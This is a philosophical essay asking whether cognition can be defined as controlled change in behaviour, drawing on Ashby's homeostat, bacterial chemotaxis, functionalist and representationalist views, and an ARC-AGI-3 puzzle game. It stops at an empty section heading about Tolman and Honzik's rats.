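# Cognition as the control of behaviour change, and what behaviour alone can show about AI systems

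## What is in dispute when someone asks whether a system is cognitive

Cognition covers perceiving, learning, remembering, reasoning and deciding, in people, in other animals and perhaps in machines. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. Some hold that a system is cognitive if it controls changes in its own behaviour as it interacts with its surroundings, whatever its internal workings. Others require either internal representations of the world or internal processes of a particular kind. This disagreement is long-standing in the study of animals and now extends to AI systems.

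One such case is FT09, a game in ARC-AGI-3, which is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games for testing AI agents. According to the design paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent gets neither instructions nor an objective. In FT09 it sees coloured grids of 64 by 64 cells. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that small patterned tiles encode which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Suppose an agent changes tiles more or less at random and fails, then starts changing only the tiles that the patterns single out and clears the level. The dispute is over whether that is cognition, and whether anyone would have to look inside the agent to know.

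AI agents now do well on games of this sort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's model in a setup that lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The score depends only on behaviour. An agent earns credit for the levels it completes, and less credit if it needs more actions than human players did. Yet the design paper lists "modeling" among the abilities under test, meaning the ability to turn raw observations into a world model that predicts what will happen. Further argument is needed to infer from the score that an agent has such a model.

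### What cognition is, how to detect it, and what explains it

Someone who asks whether a system is cognitive may be asking what cognition is (the constitutive question), how anyone could tell that a system has it (the evidential question), or what makes the system able to do what it does (the explanatory question).

Much of the dispute about cognition is over whether it is more like measles or more like being a good swimmer. With measles, it is easy to distinguish the disease from the evidence for it and the explanation of that evidence. The disease is infection with a certain virus, a doctor detects it by the rash, and an account of how the virus spreads through the body explains the rash. Someone can have a similar rash without the disease. A coach, however, finds out who swims well by watching them swim, and this is not evidence of some further, hidden thing. One good length may be a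 fluke, so the coach still needs evidence, but it is evidence about how the person swims at other times. Lungs and shoulders explain the skill but are not what the skill is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* makes the same distinction. A behaviourist in the loose sense simply requires behavioural evidence for any claim about a mind, which hardly anyone objects to. A behaviourist in the strict sense holds a doctrine about psychology or about minds, one version of which is that believing something consists in tendencies to behave in certain ways. The entry grants that the step from "behaviour is our warrant for attributing beliefs" to "believing is behaviour" is short and tempting. That step still needs a defence, because someone who holds the measles view can accept the first claim and reject the second.

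People also treat an explanation of how a system came to be as an account of what it is. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a "redescription fallacy" in which a critic reasons that because developers first train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment, predicting is all it does, and it therefore cannot reason. The training objective helps explain how the model came to behave as it does, but it does not settle what the trained model can do, let alone whether that amounts to reasoning.

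A confusion of this kind once led many psychologists to lose interest in classical conditioning, the change in behaviour that follows when two stimuli repeatedly occur together. As De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors recount in *What is learning?*, until the early 1970s many researchers equated conditioning with one proposed mechanism, the unconscious formation of links between stimulus and response. Then, in experiments, people who were unaware of how the stimuli were related showed very little conditioning, and an influential 1974 chapter concluded that there was no convincing evidence for conditioning in adult humans at all. But the experiments had discredited only the mechanism. People's behaviour did change after the pairings, and that effect still needed explaining.

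### Some plain words

Behaviour here means what a system does to its surroundings, as an outside observer can record it. A dog's bark counts, but its wish to go out does not. The system boundary is the line that inputs and outputs cross, and where to draw it is partly a choice. If a forgetful shopper uses a written list, the list is an input to a system consisting of the shopper alone. The shopper and list can also be treated as one system, which then has an excellent memory for what to buy. The same question arises for an AI model with software that stores its notes.

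A policy is the rule that relates what a system has received so far to what it does next. A night porter who ignores the first ring of the bell and opens the door at the second has a simple one. If $o_1, \dots, o_t$ are the inputs up to now and $a_t$ is the next action, the policy is a function $\pi$ with

$$a_t = \pi(o_1, \dots, o_t).$$

If the system acts partly by chance, $\pi$ gives probabilities instead. Behaviour change means that the system responds differently to the same input, so $\pi$ gives different actions for two histories that end in the same $o_t$. The FT09 agent does this when it meets the opening grid again after failing, and the porter does it at the second ring. Behaviour change alone is easy to achieve, so a view built on it also needs to require control, which means acting to bring some variable to a target or keep it there despite disturbances. $\pi$ also covers inputs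 that never arrive, so it specifies what the porter would do at a third ring even if nobody rings.

The remaining terms describe what is inside a system. A mechanism is the set of organised parts and operations that produces a behaviour; a wind-up clock and a quartz clock show the same time by different mechanisms. A representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and guides behaviour because of what it stands for. The fuel gauge is a representation inside the system of car and driver. Its needle normally follows the petrol level, the driver uses it to decide whether to stop at a filling station, and it is wrong if it sticks at half when the tank is empty. Millière and Buckner likewise require that a representation in a neural network carry information about what it stands for, that the network use this information, and that the representation can be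 wrong.

A world model is information in a system about how its environment changes, including in response to the system's own actions. For example, someone who knows an old house well can predict which room will go dark if she pulls a given fuse.

### The meanings of "functional"

Writers on all sides call their definitions functional, and they mean different things by it.

In the philosophy of mind, functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses a deliberately crude account of pain: the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. What the state is made of does not matter, so a creature of silicon could be in pain. Role functionalists take pain to be the property of being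 in some state or other that plays this role. (Realizer functionalists take it to be the particular state that plays the role, perhaps a kind of nerve activity in humans.)

The belief, the desire and the anxiety in that definition are internal states. Hilary Putnam's early version of functionalism, which treated a mind as an abstract computing machine, makes this explicit. Each line of the machine's table specifies that if the machine is in state $S_i$ and receives input $I_j$, it goes into state $S_k$ and produces output $O_l$. Two machines can produce the same outputs for every sequence of inputs and still have different tables. So under role functionalism, a system's mental states depend on how it is organised inside, whatever it is made of.

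Functional definitions in psychology leave out an organism's internal workings. De Houwer and colleagues define learning as a change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment. "Functional" here has nearly its mathematical sense, with behaviour as the dependent variable and the environment as the independent one. For example, newborn babies close their hand when something touches the palm, and the reflex later disappears. This counts as learning if the reflex disappears because the palm has been touched many times, but not if a genetically programmed change in the brain removes it regardless. In principle, an experimenter could tell which happened by varying the number of touches, without examining the brain. Their notion of behaviour is wider than behaviour at the organism's boundary, though, because it includes observable brain activity and even conscious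 thought.

Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, object that a system can learn without showing it, a problem they call "behavioral silence". They take learning to be an internal process and changed behaviour to be only evidence of it. In the classic example, a rat explores a maze with no food in it, shows no effect at the time, and later finds food there faster than it otherwise would have. De Houwer and colleagues reply that the exploration caused the later change, and that learning can involve a delay between cause and effect. But they accept that, on their view, nobody can say the rat has learned until its behaviour has changed at least once.

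That seems unnecessary. After exploring, the rat *would* run differently if food appeared, and this is already a fact about its policy. Lövdén and colleagues include "behavioral potential" in their definition, alongside a change in the system's properties. So a rat that has not yet shown what it learned is a problem for definitions that count only what a system has done, but much less of a problem for one that counts what the system would do. Such a definition still need not refer to the system's internals.

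Biologists also use "function" in another sense. The function of a heart is to pump blood, and a heart that has stopped still has that function but is failing at it. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* adopts the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view that a mechanism's function lies in the past effects that caused mechanisms of its type to spread. The same approach is used to explain how a state can misrepresent something. Suppose both flies and bees set off a certain neural state in a frog. When a bee sets it off, the state could be wrongly signalling a fly or correctly signalling "a fly or a bee". Millière and Buckner report that the usual reason for calling it an error is that evolution, or in an AI system the training process, selected the state for dealing with flies. A definition of this sort depends on the past, which a system's present behaviour and mechanism may not reveal.

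### How close a boundary-only view comes to behaviourism

If a role-functionalist definition leaves out internal states, only a relation between inputs and outputs remains. This kind of functionalism is therefore closer to behaviourism than to the functionalism most philosophers discuss. For instance, it cannot distinguish an agent that works out its moves from a lookup table that gives the same moves in response to the same histories.

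Behaviourism here means analytical behaviourism, the view that talk about minds is talk about dispositions to behave. On this view, "Henry has a toothache" means something like "Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw". The standard objection is that no mental state determines behaviour on its own. A man who believes that it will rain may leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys getting wet. Turning up at the dentist's at two o'clock expresses the belief that one has an appointment then only if one also wants to keep it. But "want" is another mental word, and translating it raises the same problem, so the translation is circular.

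A boundary-only definition of cognition largely avoids this because it specifies only which systems are cognitive. It does not translate "believes that it will rain", and it can leave the contents of particular beliefs to another theory. It is also compatible with research into mechanisms, whereas B. F. Skinner and other psychological behaviourists wanted to explain behaviour without appeal to inner processes. Concealment poses little problem for the definition, since a student who fails a test on purpose would pass it for a large enough prize, and the student's policy therefore still shows the ability.

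One objection to behaviourism does apply here. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, imagines a man called Brad who often acts jealously. We would ordinarily suppose that his jealousy causes this. But if being jealous just is the tendency to act that way, it cannot also be the cause, since nothing causes itself. Likewise, if being cognitive just is controlling changes in one's own behaviour, then "the agent changed its play because it is cognitive" does not identify a cause. A defender can answer that the mechanism is the cause and that "cognitive" describes what the mechanism achieves. I think that is a fair answer, though it gives up the idea that "cognitive" names a cause, which many researchers want to keep. Role functionalists are in a weak position to raise this objection, because critics charge that their higher-level properties don't cause anything either.

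### What researchers mean by the word

This matters largely because scientists do not share a working definition of cognition. In *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019), a set of short statements in *Current Biology*, eleven contributors give widely differing answers. The contributors were invited, so their answers are not a poll of the field.

Richard Byrne, who studies animal behaviour, counts all acquisition, storage, retrieval and processing of information as cognition. By that standard, the FT09 agent is cognitive even before it wins, and "which animals are cognitive?" is a bad question. The philosopher Tim Bayne holds that cognition requires concepts. A creature must be able to recombine them, so that if it can think "the lion wants to eat me", it can also think "I want to eat the lion". It must also be able to use a concept when the thing itself is absent. Winning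 at FT09 would not show that the agent can do either.

Barbara Webb, who works on insects and robots, uses a distinction from machine learning to define cognition. A model-free learner stores an estimate of how well each action pays off in each situation and picks the best. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to, and uses this to search possible sequences of actions for one that reaches the goal. Webb counts only model-based learning as cognition. A model-based learner can adjust quickly when the goal or the rules change, but it may not be possible to tell from a single cleared game level which kind of learner cleared it. Thomas Suddendorf makes a more general point about evidence, noting that he himself might pass a test because he understood it, guessed well or cheated.

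Cecilia Heyes thinks much of the dispute comes from two uses of the word "cognitive". "Liberals" call a process cognitive if it handles information adaptively and scientists can usefully model it as computation. "Conservatives" reserve the word for reasoning with beliefs and sentence-like thoughts. Rooks that drop stones into a tube of water to bring a floating worm within reach are cognitive in the liberal sense, but she argues that in the conservative sense they have no better claim to the word than rats that press levers for food. Bence Ölveczky thinks neuroscientists should seriously consider dropping the term.

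Heyes's diagnosis explains much of the dispute, but not all of it. Even the liberals in her account ask how a process handles information inside the system, which people who consider only the system's boundary do not ask. Agreeing to use two words also would not show whether the FT09 agent has a world model.

### Cognition and consciousness

Whether the agent is cognitive is also a separate question from whether it is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be that agent. Byrne's definition covers information processing, conscious or not. Lövdén and colleagues leave the word "experience" out of their definition of learning because it suggests awareness, which learning does not require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses beliefs and desires separately from pains and colour experiences. It reports much more doubt that a functional definition can capture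 how an experience feels than that one can capture beliefs and desires, but it notes a growing view that the two groups of states overlap.

Heyes's conservatives link cognition more closely to consciousness, since they hold that cognitive processes are typically available to conscious awareness. Their view still allows exceptions. An agent could learn FT09 and feel nothing, and a person in severe pain can suppress every outward sign of it.

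## The case for defining cognition as the control of behaviour change

A system is cognitive under this definition if it controls changes in its own behaviour, whatever is inside it. No well-known text appears to state the definition in those words. Its parts come from people who worked on different problems, and most of them attached conditions that this definition omits.

The philosopher Akagi (2021), in *Cognition as the sensitive management of an agent's behavior*, comes closest to this definition. He proposes that a process is cognitive if it is part of a mechanism that belongs to an agent, is sensitive to the agent's circumstances, and manages what the agent does. A mechanism manages behaviour if it makes a difference to which act follows in which circumstances. Akagi gives the example of the honeybee's waggle dance. Biologists disagreed for some time about whether a returning bee's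 dance guides other bees to food or merely correlates with where the food is. If the dances had turned out to have no effect, he argues, cognitive scientists would not have accepted them as cognitive mechanisms of the hive.

Akagi's formula still identifies cognition with a process in a mechanism, although he uses "mechanism" so broadly that it covers whatever a good explanation in cognitive science describes. It also doesn't require any change in how the agent responds, so an insect that reacted to each circumstance in the same way all its life could satisfy it. And he wants to capture how scientists already use the word "cognition", including their disagreements, rather than tell them how to use it.

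### Ashby's two feedback loops

The idea of controlled behaviour change owes most to W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in self-regulating systems. Ashby wanted to know how a machine made of parts without foresight could come to behave adaptively, and his answer was to give it two feedback loops. The inner loop acts on the surroundings. The outer loop changes the inner loop's settings when an "essential variable" leaves its safe range. Body temperature and blood sugar are essential variables in an animal, because the animal dies if they drift too far. Ashby called a system with both loops ultrastable. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) stresses that such a system need not have neurons or even be alive.

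In 1948 Ashby built one, the homeostat, which he later described in his book *Design for a Brain*. It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet swung from its central position, the more current its unit sent out, and these currents ran through coils around all four magnets. So each magnet pushed the others and itself. In simplified form, if $x_i$ is how far magnet $i$ has swung,

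$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^{4} a_{ij}\, x_j,$$

where $a_{ij}$ gives the strength and direction of the push from magnet $j$ on magnet $i$. With some values of $a_{ij}$ the magnets return to the centre after a nudge. With others the nudge grows until they hit their stops. That is the inner loop.

For the outer loop, each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions. Each position put a different set of strengths and directions into the circuit, and Ashby had drawn these at random. If a magnet swung past a set limit, a relay moved that unit's switch on by one position. The new setting then had a few seconds to show its effect. The switch moved again if the magnet was still out of range, and otherwise stayed where it was. The cause of the trouble had no influence on which setting came next.

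The simplest case is one unit acting only on itself. Let $u$ be the setting of its switch, and let $s$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which way round an experimenter has connected the lead outside the unit. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = s\,u\,x.$$

At the start $s = +1$ and $u = -1$, so the product is $-1$ and any swing dies away. The experimenter then reverses the lead, which changes $s$ to $-1$. The product becomes $+1$, the swing grows, and the magnet passes its limit. The switch steps, say to $u = -0.5$, but the product is still positive, at $+0.5$, and the swing keeps growing. The switch steps again, to $u = 0.8$, which makes the product $-0.8$, and the magnet settles. A swing to the right now makes the unit send current in the opposite direction from before. This is behaviour change in the strict sense, and it happened because the old response had stopped working.

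Ashby also joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre, so that they could only move together. He had not designed a response to this, but the switches stepped until the machine was stable again.

With all four switches in use, there are $25^4 = 390{,}625$ combinations. Trying them all at one every three seconds would take about two weeks, though the machine stops at the first one that works. This is a crude way to adapt, and the homeostat also keeps no record of what worked before. If the experimenter restores the original lead, the search starts again from the switches' current positions.

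An ordinary thermostat has only the inner loop. Suppose it switches a heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and someone replaces the heater with a cooler. When the room falls below 19, the cooler comes on and makes the room colder. It then stays on for good because the thermostat has no part that could reverse its rule.

### How a bacterium adapts

The gut bacterium *E. coli* also has two loops, which biologists have studied in great detail. Lyon (2015) recalls that the biochemist Daniel Koshland proposed bacterial chemotaxis, the way bacteria move up or down chemical gradients, as a model system for studying behaviour.

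The cell swims in a fairly straight line for about a second (a run), turns at random for about a tenth of a second (a tumble), then runs again. It can't steer towards food, but it tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant is rising, so runs in a good direction last longer. Because the cell is only about two thousandths of a millimetre long, it detects the rise by comparing the concentration now with that of a few seconds earlier, rather than by comparing the concentrations at its front and back.

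The fast part takes a fraction of a second. Molecules of the attractant bind to receptors on the cell's surface, this lowers the activity of an enzyme attached to them, and lower activity means fewer tumbles. The slow part takes seconds to minutes. One enzyme keeps adding small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors, which raises the activity again, and another removes tags from receptors that are active. In a simplified version of a model that Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler published in 1997, with $A$ for the activity and $m$ for the number of tags,

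$$\frac{dm}{dt} = r - bA,$$

where $r$ is the rate at which tags go on and $bA$ the rate at which they come off. The number of tags stops changing only when $A = r/b$. The concentration of the attractant does not appear in that expression. So at any steady concentration, within limits, the cell returns to the same rate of tumbling. Engineers call this integral control, because the tags add up the past deviations from the target.

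Suppose a cell tumbles once a second in a uniform solution of strength 10. Someone raises the strength to 20, and the cell almost stops tumbling. A few minutes later it tumbles once a second again. The cell therefore responds to the same input, 20, differently at first than it does later. If the strength then drops back to 10, the cell tumbles almost constantly, although it tumbled only once a second at 10 before.

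The outer loops of the two systems have different functions, though. The homeostat's switches move only when its behaviour is failing. The bacterium's tags change continually, restoring a level of enzyme activity whether or not the cell has found food. If a rising attractant always led to poison, the tags would still not make the cell turn away from it.

van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006), in *Principles of minimal cognition*, use *E. coli* to argue that cognition at its simplest is sensorimotor coordination. They add a condition that Ashby did not have: the coordination must belong to a system that produces and maintains itself, as a living cell does. Lyon and Keijzer likewise treat natural cognition as a biological function, one that lets an organism find its way in a niche that it partly creates.

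In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (2004), Paul Bourgine and John Stewart call a system cognitive if its sensory inputs trigger actions that satisfy a viability constraint, meaning that they keep the system within the conditions under which it can continue. Much like Ashby's essential variables, this criterion supplies a standard of success, but it does not require behaviour to change. A cell whose reflexes never varied would meet it if those reflexes kept the cell alive.

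### Learning and higher-order control

The emphasis on change comes from psychology, where De Houwer and colleagues define learning as behaviour change caused by regularities in the environment. A regularity may be one event that recurs, two events that occur together, or an act that regularly has a certain consequence. They also call learning "ontogenetic adaptation", meaning adaptation within an individual's lifetime, in contrast to the adaptation of a species by natural selection.

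Jan De Houwer and Sean Hughes later extended the definition from organisms to genes, machines and groups. A gene's behaviour is its expression, and its environment includes the rest of the cell. If its expression changes because of a regularity in that environment, the gene has learned. A program likewise learns if its outputs change because of patterns in the data it receives. De Houwer and Hughes distinguish learning from programming and damage. An engineer who edits the code or damages the processor also changes what the machine does, but the change isn't caused by a regularity in the machine's environment.

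Learning in this sense does not require control. A dog that has been sick on every car journey may come to tremble at the sight of the car. It has learned, even if the trembling does not keep any variable near a target. A process of control can also change behaviour without learning in this sense. If a single knock pushes one of the homeostat's magnets past its limit, the switch steps to a new position and the machine then responds differently, although no regularity caused the change.

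The philosopher Wayne Christensen connects cognition with control more directly. *Cognition as high-order control* starts from the claim, which he thinks few would dispute, that the ultimate function of cognition is to control behaviour. It proposes that cognition is a form of high-order control, which regulates other controllers. A feeding bird, for instance, needs its head both to peck and to watch for hawks, so something has to determine when it does each.

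Christensen argues in *The evolutionary origins of volition* (2006) that evolution might favour layers of control with an executive system at the top, because many complex systems are liable to interfere with one another when they interact, and because an animal needs to focus on one thing. He is responding to the view that many fairly simple systems compete and cooperate inside an animal, and that its apparently central decisions are an illusion. He had already argued in *Self-directedness, integration and higher cognition* (2004) that more complex senses and movements create pressure for control that integrates them, and for learning about the context of an action.

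This is a hypothesis about animals' internal workings. Executive systems and Ashby's adjustable settings are both parts of mechanisms. Van Duijn and colleagues require a living organisation. Two of the definitions leave out internal workings, but Bourgine and Stewart's doesn't require any change in behaviour, and De Houwer and his co-authors define learning, not cognition. The behaviour-control view leaves out internal workings, as those two definitions do, and requires control, as the cyberneticists do. This combination may still be a good one, but none of these sources can be cited alone as authority for it.

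### Response, changed response, controlled change

The view needs to distinguish three grades of behaviour. A *response* is an output that depends on an input, like the thermostat's. A *changed response* is a different output to the same input, as when a door spring weakens with use and the same push opens the door further. A *controlled change* is a changed response that keeps some variable near a target or brings it back there, and the system would have changed differently if the situation had required it. On this view, only controlled change makes a system cognitive.

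The last condition rules out changes that suit the situation only by luck. A worn door spring might happen to suit a new, weaker owner, but it would have weakened just as much if the new owner had been strong. The homeostat meets the condition because its switch would have stopped at a different setting if the lead had been reversed. The agent that starts changing only the tiles picked out by the patterns in FT09 meets it if different patterns would have led it to change different tiles.

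*E. coli* also meets the definition, in a narrow way. When the background concentration changes, it keeps its tumbling rate steady by changing how it responds to any given concentration. This may or may not be enough for cognition, but the definition sets no minimum range.

The phrase "control of behaviour change" is a problem because it can suggest that the changes themselves are what is controlled. *Control of perception should be operationalized as a fundamental property*, a commentary based on William Powers's perceptual control theory, argues that a feedback loop uses behaviour to control what the system perceives and does not control behaviour as such. A driver in a gusty wind constantly moves the steering wheel to keep the car's position in its lane, as she sees it, constant. Similarly, the homeostat changes its behaviour to hold its magnets near their targets, but has no target for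 the changes themselves. The definition makes sense if "controls changes in its own behaviour" means that the changes serve to control something, and it is hard to see what else it could mean.

### One fixed rule, seen through different windows

The main technical difficulty is that, in one sense, a learner never changes its policy. The policy is a function $f$ of the learner's whole history of inputs, $h$, and experience lengthens $h$ without changing $f$.

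*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) formally models an agent with a finite set of internal states and one transition function. The function takes the agent's current state, what it perceives and the condition of the world, and returns the next value of each. The state holds anything the agent learns from experience, and the transition function stays the same throughout.

To find a change in policy, an observer has to divide the history into a recent part $w$, the last $k$ inputs, and an earlier part $e$. The observer can then ask how the system responds to the recent part, given the earlier one:

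$$\pi_e(w) = f(e, w).$$

If two earlier histories give different functions $\pi_e$, the policy has changed. Whether they do depends on $k$, the length of the window. The night porter who opens the door only at the second ring counts as changing his response if the window covers one ring, but as following one fixed rule if it covers two. Even the thermostat counts as changing its response if the window is short enough, because at 20 degrees its heater is on if the room has been warming from 19 and off if it has been cooling from 21.

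Likewise, over a window of a second, *E. coli* changes how it responds to a given concentration, but over an hour it follows one fixed rule for responding to rises and falls. Whether it counts as cognitive on the behaviour-control view therefore depends on the window, and anyone applying the view has to choose that window without looking inside the system.

One way is to count only changes that show up through every finite window. This would exclude the thermostat if the room kept moving between the two thresholds, and *E. coli*, since the distant past eventually stops mattering to it. The homeostat's switches keep their positions indefinitely, so a disturbance last month could still affect its response today. But the same is true of a lamp with a pull cord. Whether the next pull turns it on or off depends on whether the number of pulls so far is odd or even, however many there have been.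 The lamp doesn't control anything, so the view can still exclude it. However, the test also excludes anyone whose learning fades with time. A person who learns a phone number and forgets it a week later has surely learned it.

A better way is to measure how quickly past inputs stop affecting behaviour. An experimenter can give the system a brief input and record how much it still affects behaviour after different lengths of time. *E. coli* responds to a sudden change in a fraction of a second and adapts over a much longer time. A time window longer than the response but shorter than the adaptation separates the two, and the experimenter can find it from the cell's movements alone. This works when the system has clearly separate timescales. If a system's memories fade at every rate from milliseconds to years, no window is a clearly better choice than the others.

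If I were defending this view, I would argue that the best option is to let the task set the window. To steady the homeostat's magnet when the lead is one way round, a short-window rule must send the current in one direction for a swing to the right. With the lead reversed, it must send the current in the other direction. No single short-window rule works in both situations, but the homeostat ends up stable in both, so its short-window rule has changed in the way the situation required. An experimenter can establish this by swapping the lead and watching the magnet.

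The result still depends on the window and the range of situations. Over a long enough window, the homeostat also follows one rule, which is to keep its present setting until a magnet goes out of range and then step to the next. A defender of the definition can accept this, since an engineer who calls a bridge stable also has some range of loads in mind. But then "is it cognitive?" can't be answered without specifying a window and a range of situations, which is awkward for a view about what cognition is.

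Looking inside a system would not necessarily settle whether its policy has changed. In the homeostat the switches are separate parts, so it is natural to call their positions the policy and the swings of the magnets the behaviour. A language model in use has fixed weights (the numbers set by training), yet it may answer the same question differently after a few worked examples in its prompt. Its policy has changed if the policy includes the model's temporary internal activity, but not if the policy is only the weights. People who agree about the mechanism can still disagree about which of these to count as the policy.

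### Reasons to leave the inside out

The behaviour-control view defines cognition only by what happens at a system's boundary, so it can apply whatever the system is made of and however it is organised inside. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* credits cybernetics with the same neutrality about materials, since cybernetic analyses cover people, other animals, computers and hybrids of these, and researchers have since looked for cognition in plants and active materials. Role functionalism is also neutral about materials, but not about internal organisation. Neutrality about internal organisation matters if researchers want to compare a bacterium with a machine before they know whether the two are organised in similar ways.

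Defining cognition as the control of behaviour change also avoids circular reasoning. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* observes that researchers often equate animal cognition with the processes that produce flexible behaviour. If a crow then bends a wire into a hook, its flexibility can't be evidence for such processes, because the definition has already linked the two. The article objects to building a cause into a definition before anyone has established that it is the cause. On the behaviour-control view, the crow's controlled change of behaviour is the cognition, and experiments can establish what produces it. In *Psychological Engineering*, De Houwer, Hughes and Barnes-Holmes similarly recommend treating functional and cognitive research as separate levels of explanation that support each other. The reasoning becomes circular again, however, if someone calls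 the crow cognitive because of its behaviour and then assumes that it must have reasoned.

Another advantage of the definition is that experimenters can measure what it mentions. Barnes-Holmes (2016) explains that functional psychologists aim to influence behaviour as well as predict it, so they look for environmental variables that someone could manipulate. If an adult with learning disabilities sometimes becomes aggressive, they might record what happens before and after each episode, then change one of those things. Experimenters can study control in the same way. Powers proposed testing whether a system controls a variable by pushing on the variable and seeing whether it moves as far as it would if nothing opposed the push. When something pushes on the car, the driver cancels the push, which shows that she is controlling the car's position.

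This test has two limits. A marble in a bowl also resists a push, though it doesn't meet the definition because it never changes how it responds. The more serious limit is that a policy covers every possible history, and an experimenter can try only a few. The definition therefore makes cognition measurable, but only by sampling those histories.

### Whether the view confuses cognition with behaviour

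In *Cognition and behavior*, Aizawa (2017) asks whether advocates of embodied, enactive and extended cognition think that cognition is a type of behaviour, or that researchers should understand cognitive processes through behaviours they already recognise as cognitive. The worry is that such views confuse cognition with its effects. Akagi, who cites Aizawa on this point, reports that most cognitive scientists use "cognition" for the processes that produce behaviour, not for the behaviour itself. If they are right, the behaviour-control view is about something other than cognition.

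The view concerns how a system's responses would change in various circumstances, not any particular piece of behaviour, so it can apply to a system that is doing nothing. Suppose a woman sits still for thirty seconds and works out 17 times 24. An observer sees no behaviour. But if someone had asked her for the product at the start, she would have had to stop and think, and at the end she would say "408" at once. Her policy has changed, which is enough on this view to show that something happened. The view gives no way to tell whether she multiplied 17 by 20 and added 68 or did it some other way, though many psychologists would call her method the interesting part.

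Paralysis is a harder case for the view. Occasionally a patient wakes during surgery while a drug still blocks her muscles, and she hears the surgeon tell a joke but cannot move. If she repeats the joke the next day, her policy during the surgery already included that later response, so she can count as cognitive throughout. If the paralysis is permanent and complete, no input will ever produce an output. A defender could then draw the boundary further in, around the brain, and count nerve signals as its behaviour. That is sensible, but presumably because the brain is where the cognition is, and the view was meant to work without such reasons. Aizawa's worry therefore shows that the view sometimes needs a prior assumption about where cognition happens to find the right boundary, though it does not show that the view rests on a confusion.

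### Control without purpose

Enactivists hold that cognition is something living beings do as they make sense of their surroundings. *Beyond Control* (2026) describes a split between enactivists who see purposiveness as the core of their approach and those who see it as a pre-scientific crutch that the mathematics of dynamical systems will eventually replace.

Those who favour a definition based on purpose object that a control system's target can come from anywhere. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees because a householder set the dial, and nothing is at stake for the thermostat. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* replies that Ashby had already dealt with this, since essential variables are the system's own conditions of survival and so give it internal norms. That is a good reply for animals but a poor one for the homeostat, because Ashby chose the limits on its magnets, and the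 machine would have come to no harm if they had stayed against their stops.

*E. coli* shows that even a living thing can control its behaviour successfully without achieving its purpose. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, point out that whether glucose is an attractant depends on the bacterium as well as on glucose's chemistry. The behaviour-control view can accept this, since what a cell swims towards is a fact about its policy. But *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. When it does, both of its loops work perfectly and its control has not failed, yet someone who thinks the cell swims in order to feed will say that it has made a mistake.

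A defender could add Bourgine and Stewart's viability constraint, so that the mistake counts as a failure to keep the cell going. An observer can see that a cell is starving without looking inside it. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, instead locate error in a breakdown of coordination among an agent's goals and its patterns of perceiving and acting. In their example, a well-known infant mistake, a baby who has several times found a toy in one place watches someone hide it in another and still reaches for the first place. The reach is an error because it no longer fits the goal of getting the toy. Viability does not explain the error, since the baby is in no danger. But to apply this account, an observer has to attribute goals to the baby, and behaviour alone may not always determine which ones.

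Alternatively, one can deny that a cognitive system needs purposes of its own. A chess player who plays only because her father makes her is still thinking about chess. Similarly, the homeostat would still count as cognitive, with Ashby's limits as its targets, and so would an AI agent that pursues a goal its developers chose. If cognition required viability, the homeostat would not qualify, and the behaviour-control view would lose its clearest example.

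## The case that cognition requires internal representations

Someone who thinks that cognition requires representations will deny that the homeostat is cognitive, however well it adapts. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended this view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Scientists can describe a brain as molecules, cells or circuits, but for Fodor and Pylyshyn a level of description is cognitive only if the states at that level encode states of the world. On this view, an account of how the belief that the last bus has gone leads someone to start walking is an account of thinking, but an account of how sodium ions cross a nerve membrane is not, though thinking may depend on that process.

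Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa added a condition on where a representation's meaning comes from. In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), they answered Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who had argued that a notebook could be part of a forgetful man's memory. Adams and Aizawa wanted a "mark of the cognitive" that would explain why it could not. They proposed that cognitive processes involve non-derived content and are causal processes of a particular kind.

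A blue line on a map has derived content. It means a stream because people who make and use maps settled on that convention. A walker's memory that the stream runs behind the church also has content, since it is true or false depending on where the stream is, but no convention gives that pattern of brain activity its meaning. If she needed a legend to understand her memory, she would need another meaningful state to understand the legend, and so on, so some content must have a source other than convention. Adams and Aizawa left open whether every step of a cognitive process needs this non-derived content. Someone who does a sum by picturing written numerals, for example, is using conventional symbols in her head.

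It is hard to say what that other source is, so this condition relies on a theory that nobody has yet completed. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Fodor's answer in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. A cleverly painted mule can make someone think "zebra". Fodor held that the thought is still about zebras because mules trigger it only because zebras do, while zebras would trigger it whether or not mules did. Other philosophers appeal to natural selection, and none of these theories has won general agreement. In *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, Williams (2017) quotes a complaint that no scientist knows how mental representations represent.

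The notes an AI agent writes for itself have derived content, because they are in English. Its internal activations are a harder case, because nobody assigned them meanings. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the role that natural selection plays in biological theories of content, because it retains settings that reduce prediction error. They think it doesn't matter that changes in training, unlike mutations, are not random. A sceptic can object that training selected the activations for predicting text, not for tracking streams or zebras. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world may be a good way to predict text.

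### Tolman and Honzik's rats

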